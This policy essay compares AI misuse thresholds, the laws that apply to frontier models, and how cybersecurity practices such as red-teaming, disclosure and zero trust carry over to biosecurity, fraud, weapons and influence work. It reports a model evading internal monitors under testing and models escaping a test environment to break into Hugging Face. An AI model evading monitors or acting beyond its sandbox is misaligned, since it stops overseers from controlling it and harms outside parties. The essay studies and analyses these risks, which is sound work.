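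Some risk remained when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That may well be right, but it doesn't quantify the risk, and others could disagree, on the same evidence, about what is sufficient.

### Should thresholds cover smaller harms?

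OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company still bans political manipulation and investigates influence operations, but no test result in this area can delay a model's release. All three companies treat fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons similarly, even though these domains have many documented cases of misuse.

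The main argument for reserving thresholds for catastrophes is that some harms leave no chance to learn from mistakes. A company that notices a new kind of scam can ban the accounts and improve its classifiers, but it can't correct its mistakes this way after a pandemic has started. OpenAI also argues that a high threshold directs attention to the worst risks. According to the Belfer Center, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern.

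There is also a practical argument against a threshold for fraud. Thresholds hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, which helps only if the model can do something that older ones can't. Older models are often good enough for fraud, so a fraud threshold would hold back nearly every new model while fraudsters could still use all the old ones.

Smaller harms, by contrast, are already happening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports steep growth in cyberattacks and in sexual abuse material made with AI, including fake nude images of real people. Many small cases can also add up to a large loss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Americans reported losing more than $1 billion in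 total to romance scams in 2025, but no single scam comes close to that amount.

Narrow thresholds can also miss abilities in other domains. No biology or cyber test would have shown that Opus 5 was mostly better at programming drones than the Mythos models.

The commentary on OpenAI's framework takes a roughly middle position. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably occur and be noticed before large-scale misuse occurs, at least with models that a company can withdraw. If so, records of ordinary misuse also help in judging catastrophic risk. The argument fails for open-weight models, and it is weak for biology, where a competent attacker might not cause a series of small incidents first.

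It seems right to reserve the power to stop a release for harms that are severe and hard to reverse, but that doesn't justify having no fixed triggers for other harms. A company could commit to act when it finds a certain number of fraud victims, or when investigators take too long to detect surveillance projects. NIST's guidance allows for this, since it covers sexual abuse images as well as weapons and recommends updating risk estimates with evidence of real misuse. For child safety, Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature and see the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. More capability testing would do little to improve standardisation or adoption.

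### What the law requires

Company thresholds are mostly voluntary, but governments have begun to add powers of their own.

| Measure | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Models, with extra duties for the most capable |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Yes | Particular uses, whichever model someone chooses |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | How developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk |
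| US federal testing framework | No | The most capable models, before release |
| US export controls | Yes | Who may receive a model |
| NIST's misuse guidance | No | Models, and deliberate misuse of them |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance names four main risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This is presumably why OpenAI includes manipulation in its framework for legal compliance after dropping it from its voluntary one. But OpenAI has defined no risk tiers for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release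 may work better than testing beforehand.

The EU AI Act bans particular harmful practices, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out most weapons work and much of intelligence agencies' surveillance.

The United States has no comparable federal law. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The government's actions that month made the framework look less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's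 request. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Export controls can take effect much faster than a fine, but they are a blunt way to manage misuse because they determine who may have a model, regardless of what that person wants to do with it. It is also hard to know what the government considers too risky, whereas a company can read the EU's rules before it trains a model. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

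California's law is closer to the companies' own frameworks and, like their thresholds, concentrates on very large harms. OpenAI's legal framework describes how the company meets the state's requirements, which include documenting how it manages catastrophic risks and reporting critical safety incidents. Ordinary criminal law still applies to a person who commits fraud with an agent, but it sets no limit on how much fraud risk a developer may accept.

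All the measures in the table apply to an agent through the model inside it or through what somebody does with it, rather than treating agents as a separate category. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) does address agents specifically. It was published by NIST, NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), and gives voluntary advice on monitoring agents, shutting them down and notifying the government when something goes wrong. The advice covers only agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, so it excludes an agent that breaks into a hospital's network because a criminal told it to.

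## Does risk management from cybersecurity work in other domains?

Cybersecurity practices that protect software, records and payments carry over fairly well to other domains, because DNA suppliers and banks depend on those things too. They help much less where the weak point is a person's immune system or their trust in a stranger. Each practice relies on a condition that computer networks usually meet, but biology, weapons development, fraud and influence operations meet only some of these conditions.

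### Catalogues of attacker behaviour

MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking methods, is useful because intruders attack constantly and reuse the same methods. Its editors can draw on many real cases, and criminals learn little from descriptions of methods they already use.

Fraud meets this condition. Scam compounds repeat the same few stages, from finding victims to taking their money, so a bank that recognises an early stage can act before the scammers take the money. Influence operations also reuse methods, which researchers catalogue in DISARM, a framework they modelled on ATT&CK. DISARM helps investigators compare operations but doesn't measure whether anyone believed the material.

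Weapons programmes are too few and too varied for a good catalogue of their engineering, and a detailed one would also teach readers how to build weapons. Their purchasing methods are more repetitive. The buyer in Moscow hid the real customers and planned to send goods through another country. These tricks are familiar enough that governments publish lists of warning signs for exporters.

In biology there are hardly any cases to catalogue. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). James Diggans, Twist's head of biosecurity, thinks the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". Diggans also chairs an industry group, and a supplier can't count dangerous orders it failed to recognise. But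 even ten times as many cases would make a very short catalogue, and adding imagined attacks would suggest methods to potential attackers.

The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC) maintains a shared definition of dangerous genetic sequences, so suppliers don't each have to write their own. The SBRC has very little funding. In a public appeal, it asked for between $162,500 and $539,800 to operate for another year. By comparison, Anthropic alone put $35 million in usage credits towards securing open-source software.

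### Red-teaming

Red-teaming works when testers have a realistic target that they can break without hurting anybody. For example, AISI can let an agent take over a simulated company network and then reset it.

Biology meets the condition only while the work stays on a computer. In 2024, UNMC, a US medical university, described a test of DNA suppliers in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered and received all the genetic material needed to recreate a past pandemic virus. The test was more convincing than a simulation, but it also gave the testers the material. Making a suspected toxin to see whether it works might breach the treaties against biological weapons, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Michigan Public.

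An AI company can test its model's guidance code in a simulator, but it can't test hardware on a firing range as a military can, so it will know less about whether the code would work in a real missile.

Realistic fraud tests require deceiving people. This is manageable for phishing, because a university can send its staff a fake email that links to a training page. A realistic test of romance scams would mean deceiving someone for months, which no employer could justify, and people who had agreed to the details beforehand would be on their guard. Tests of influence operations have the same problem on a larger scale. Platforms can still test whether their systems detect fake accounts without showing the accounts' posts to the public.

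### How researchers repaired DNA screening

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone who owns the faulty part, can repair it before attackers find the fault, and can get the repair to everyone who needs it. PHP's developers only narrowly managed this in October 2026, because news of the flaws leaked. The best-documented attempt to use coordinated disclosure outside cybersecurity involves the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders.

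In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, used AI to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer, and worked with two leading DNA suppliers to test whether screening would catch the new versions. The screening mostly failed, and up to 100% of the new versions passed, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

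The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Horvitz brought a paper on the result to the workshop, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised against distributing it. The researchers then treated the gap as a zero-day, a term for a software flaw that attackers could use before its maker has a fix. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how Horvitz consulted the company's security staff and adopted the procedure of computer emergency response teams, which tell the people who can repair a flaw and keep it confidential until it is fixed. Suppliers, software makers, biosecurity organisations and officials worked on the problem confidentially for ten months.

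*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing screening tools could recognise AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The researchers generated roughly 76,000 digital variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the variants. The tools' makers then updated their software, and the researchers tested it again.

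| Test | What the tools had to recognise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 2023 | Redesigned versions of ricin | Up to 100% passed undetected |
| Full study, before the patches | Variants of 72 harmful proteins | The worst tool missed more than 75% |
| Full study, after the patches | Variants that seemed likelier to work | The tools caught 97% on average |
| Follow-up, July 2026 | Short pieces of such variants | Two of four tools did well unchanged; newer versions of the other two improved |

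The figure for the worst tool comes from *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story about the study. The 97% comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. The improvement was clearly large, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give its size. The first figure describes a single tool, while the 97% is an average that counts only the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to keep the original protein's function.

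About 3% of the more likely variants still got through. In hacking, a defence that missed 3% of attempts might be nearly useless, because an agent can easily try thousands of times. But a DNA order comes with a customer's name and a payment, and a supplier that flags one item may then examine everything else that customer has ordered. A 3% miss rate is less worrying here, provided that suppliers do follow up.

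Microsoft concedes that the comparison with a zero-day "isn't perfect", since nobody was exploiting the gap. That difference seems minor, because software researchers also find many flaws before attackers do. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes a more important one. Flaws in screening tools tend to affect several products at once, partly because they rely on the same public data and understanding of biology. So a customer can't simply switch to an unaffected product, and every maker has to know about the flaw at the same time. The SBRC has written data-sharing agreements for this purpose, based on those used in cybersecurity, and has already handled a second case. It is trying to set up a permanent working group.

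### Deciding who could read the results

Software researchers usually publish the details of a flaw once a patch is out. Wittmann's team found it much harder to decide how much to publish. Some of the officials and biosecurity experts they consulted wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to limit what attackers could learn. The journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague to reproduce.

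The solution, described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, was to publish the paper but restrict access to the sensitive data and code. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds this material in tiers based on how dangerous it could be. Researchers who want access state their identity, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that can include confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material when the risk falls, and can pass its role to another organisation if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

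This differs from ordinary software disclosure in two ways. Nearly two years passed between the first test and publication, while the usual limit for software is 90 days, and some details may never become public. The delay makes sense because the patches fixed only the screening. The design software remained available to anyone, so full publication could have helped people look for another gap in the screening.

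The repair was also possible only because there was already a screening tool to update. Michigan Public describes an earlier experiment in which an AI system designed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents and unfamiliar ones that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers withheld the structures and made none of the substances. They had no equivalent tool to update, so all they could do was warn people.

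Biologists also have few agreed rules for deciding what is too dangerous to publish. At a workshop of the US National Academies, Diggans called for "more formal norms" on where to draw the line. Software security at least has a default disclosure deadline, which people can dispute in particular cases.

### Would the redesigned proteins have worked?

Wittmann's team made no proteins, so the first study couldn't show how dangerous the gap had been. Scientists from Microsoft, Twist and NIST later tested this in a laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). They found that a redesigned protein didn't necessarily do the same job as the original, even when its predicted shape was nearly the same. They concluded that AI design systems could not yet reliably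 rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening.

This suggests the gap was less dangerous than the detection rates made it look. Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans worked on both studies, so the evidence isn't fully independent, and toxins may behave differently from the stand-ins. But an outside expert, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, made a similar point when the screening study came out in October 2025. He said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that getting from a sequence to enough working toxin was "far from a simple process" and required expertise, equipment, time and money.

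In July 2026, much of the original team reported tests of the patched tools on short pieces of redesigned sequences (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two of the four tools exceeded the standard in the US government's screening framework. Of the other two, one missed too many harmful pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

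The same study warns that even the patched tools will fail if AI can design working proteins that barely resemble anything known. Current design software mostly can't do this. Researchers are developing tools that would predict what a sequence does, but none is ready to use. Ordinary tests may not reveal the weakness, because a tool that does well on ordinary sequences may do worse on engineered ones. In a blinded NIST trial described in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool reached at least 95% sensitivity on ordinary sequences.

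Getting a fix to everyone is also harder than in software, because some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders at all. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. In *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, IFP also counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the problem.

### Repairing weaknesses in the other domains

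Companies can fix some of the weaknesses that fraud exploits. If a researcher finds that an app can hide its real features during an app store's review, the store can change the review. If scammers exploit a gap in a bank's payment checks, the bank can close it. Private disclosure followed by a fix should work in both cases. But no update can stop lonely people from trusting a flattering stranger. Warnings and education help a little, and each person has to learn separately.

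With influence operations, too, a platform can fix only some of the weaknesses being exploited. It can repair a sign-up process that lets one operator open a thousand accounts, but it can't directly change what readers already believe. Disclosure is also more awkward than in cybersecurity, because telling the public about an operation is part of the remedy but draws more attention to its material.

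In weapons development, the weakness often belongs to a government. A loophole in an export rule is like a flaw in software, except that closing it can require agreement among several countries. A military will repair a weakness in its air defence system in secret, if it can, and has no reason ever to publish the details.

### Should biology adopt zero trust?

Companies once protected their networks mainly at the edge, on the assumption that anyone already inside was probably an employee. Under zero trust, being inside the network doesn't give anyone access. The system checks who is asking each time someone opens a file or connects to a server, and gives them only the access they need. Designers also assume that an intruder has already got in, so they divide the network into compartments to limit the damage and keep logs to trace it.

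A 2025 perspective article, *Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation*, argues that biosecurity should make the same change because defences that check for a list of known pathogens will miss new ones, which AI may make easier to design. Perimeter defences in cybersecurity similarly fail when an intruder finds another way in. The article proposes secure tracking of biological designs, regular red-teaming and shared threat intelligence, with security built in from the start.

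The premise is sound, and *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the same weakness in DNA screening. Several years earlier, *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* had already recommended that gene suppliers borrow from cybersecurity.

Parts of zero trust would fit biology fairly easily. A DNA supplier could check orders from a longtime university customer as carefully as orders from a stranger. A laboratory robot could check a design again before running it, even if the supplier had approved the DNA. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers already check both customers and sequences. NTI's *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools* proposes similar checks for design software, with stricter checks for riskier tools and safeguards against researchers unfairly losing access.

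The assumption of a breach is much harder to transfer. A company that finds an intruder can cancel the stolen password, disconnect the affected computers and restore its files from a backup. Once a contagious pathogen has left a laboratory, the equivalent measures are testing, isolation and vaccines, and none of them undoes an infection. Zero trust became popular partly because companies accepted that they couldn't keep every intruder out and tried to contain them better. People working in biosecurity can't rely on containment as much, so they have to put more effort into prevention. Assuming a breach is still useful advice for health agencies, which need to detect outbreaks early, but better identity checks won't help them do that.

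Constant checking also takes more work in biology. A computer can verify a password in a fraction of a second, while a specialist may need hours to decide whether a flagged gene is dangerous. If almost nobody is attempting misuse, specialists will spend nearly all of those hours reviewing the work of honest scientists. Stateful monitoring has the same problem when misuse is rare. A central record of biological designs would also be a tempting target, since it would contain companies' trade secrets along with any dangerous designs.

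A state programme like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat could also pass every check, because its scientists were who they said they were. Zero trust is good at exposing impersonation, which is the usual trick in hacking but may not be the main danger in biology.

Checking a customer's identity more often also fails to stop scams in which the victim sends the money, because the bank is already dealing with its real customer, who has the right password and wants to pay. Checking the recipient is more useful, and UK banks already compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. An exporter of weapons parts can check the buyer at every sale but usually cannot track the goods after delivery. Applying zero trust to political speech would mean identifying everyone who posts, which would expose dissidents to the surveillance agencies trying to find them.

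### Sharing intelligence and reporting incidents

Threat intelligence is worth sharing when attackers reuse something recognisable and more than one defender can see it. Hackers reuse servers and malware. Scammers reuse bank accounts, phone numbers and websites, so fraud meets this condition at least as well as hacking does, although the information goes out of date quickly. Influence operators reuse accounts and phrases. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation, so sharing can work there too. In weapons cases, the most useful information is often the name of a front company. Intelligence agencies may know the name but be unwilling to reveal how they got it.

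Biology has its own body for sharing threat information, the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which appears in EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). It will have little to share because so few attackers are known, but even one warning could matter if it stopped a customer refused by one supplier from ordering from another. The risk is that suppliers share too much. An order can reveal unpublished research, and a mistaken warning could cut a scientist off from every supplier.

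Incident reporting requires someone to notice that something went wrong, have a reason to admit it, and tell people who can use the lesson. In late August 2026, OpenAI published a report on its models' accidental break-in at Hugging Face and acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Other companies can learn from an admission like this, but many would leave it out of their own reports because it's embarrassing.

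Some fraud victims never learn that they were defrauded, and others are too ashamed to report it. A reporting system for fraud would therefore also need reports from banks, app stores and AI companies. Influence operations rarely have an obvious victim or a clear moment when the incident happened. A platform can report the accounts it removed, which is useful but isn't a good measure of the harm. Weapons developers won't report their own projects, so suppliers and AI companies would have to report anything suspicious they notice.

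### What cybersecurity could learn from biosecurity

Cybersecurity can also learn from other domains. In *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?*, Corn draws on experience of a university biosafety committee, which oversees work with dangerous organisms. Corn found that laboratories had rigorous, audited procedures for training and incident reporting, and was startled by how seriously researchers took them. Corn believes cybersecurity has nothing comparable.

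Biosafety committees also review risky experiments before they start. In much of cybersecurity, engineers release something first and repair it later, which is reasonable for most software but less so for tests of a powerful hacking agent. Before OpenAI's July test, a committee of outsiders might have asked what would happen if the models got out of their test environment, though it might also have missed the problem. A review that takes weeks would be useless to a company in the middle of a break-in, so prior review suits planned research on dangerous capabilities much better than everyday defence.

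Biosecurity also has stronger norms. Treaties ban biological weapons outright, while governments still argue about which cyberattacks are acceptable. Corn thinks shared expectations, such as not attacking hospitals, influence behaviour even when nobody can fully enforce them. But the Soviet Union built up its Biopreparat weapons programme after signing the treaty against biological weapons, and an extortion gang has less reputation to lose than a state. Corn also warns that norms designed for rare and visible events are a poor fit for hacking, which is constant and often ambiguous.

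Corn was responding to an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that drew the opposite lesson. By Corn's account, the article criticised biosecurity for concentrating on weapons and neglecting risks between catastrophe and harmless research, such as laboratory accidents and the misuse of common tools. Cybersecurity teams are more used to a range of threats, from petty crime to state espionage. Both arguments can be right, because people in each field have put most effort into the events they see most clearly.

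### Disclosure is disputed in cybersecurity too

Cryptographers have traditionally published the weaknesses they find, because people trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. Anthropic followed this tradition in July 2026 with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a new method for digital signatures and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

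More serious findings followed when Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which announced on December 2 that American companies had made such discoveries. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day. Both could be true if the danger is serious but still some way off. Outsiders could not check, because neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected algorithms.

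The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

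Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI defended the research in a joint statement on December 5, but they restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and promised more safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

These weaknesses are being kept secret because they are in the mathematics. No single company can patch them, and everyone who uses the affected methods has to move to new ones. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Switching also can't protect messages that someone intercepted and stored earlier. A 90-day deadline is meant for repairs that take weeks, so it would make little sense here.

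Secrecy also has drawbacks. A hospital or bank that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't tell which of its systems to move first. If another laboratory finds the same flaw, attackers could have the details while most defenders don't. The companies have responded by publicly recommending the newer post-quantum standards while keeping the flaw secret. This resembles the DNA screening case, except that qualified biologists can apply to IBBIS for the withheld material. The joint statement gives outside cryptographers no way to apply for the details, and creating one would make the companies' claims easier to trust.

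The two cases suggest that how long a fix takes matters more than whether the weakness is digital or biological. Early publication is usually right when defenders can install a fix within days and attackers may soon find the weakness anyway. It is much harder to justify when a fix takes years or doesn't exist. The table applies the same reasoning to the other practices.

| Practice | Transfers well | Needs changing | Fails |
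|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues of attacker behaviour | Fraud, and most influence operations | Weapons: list purchasing tricks, not engineering. Biology: list dangerous sequences | Biology, as a record of real attacks, because there are too few |
| Red-teaming | DNA screening software, bank and platform controls | Biology: use harmless stand-ins. Weapons: use simulators | Making real pathogens, or deceiving the public to see what persuades them |
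| Coordinated disclosure and patching | DNA screening, payment systems, app-store review | Biology: allow longer delays and restrict sensitive data permanently | Human trust, beliefs and immune systems, which have no maintainer |
| Zero trust | Repeated checks on DNA orders, laboratory robots and payments | Fraud: check the recipient. Weapons: follow goods after delivery | Containing an outbreak; identifying everyone who posts about politics |
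| Threat intelligence sharing | Fraud and influence operations | Biology: protect unpublished research and allow appeals. Weapons: declassify names that exporters need | Where attackers leave nothing that a second defender could recognise |
| Incident reporting | Laboratories and AI companies | Fraud: require reports from companies as well as victims | Influence operations, as a measure of harm |
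| Prior review, borrowed from biosecurity | Planned tests of dangerous AI capabilities | Cybersecurity: set short deadlines and include outsiders | Emergency response, where defenders have hours |
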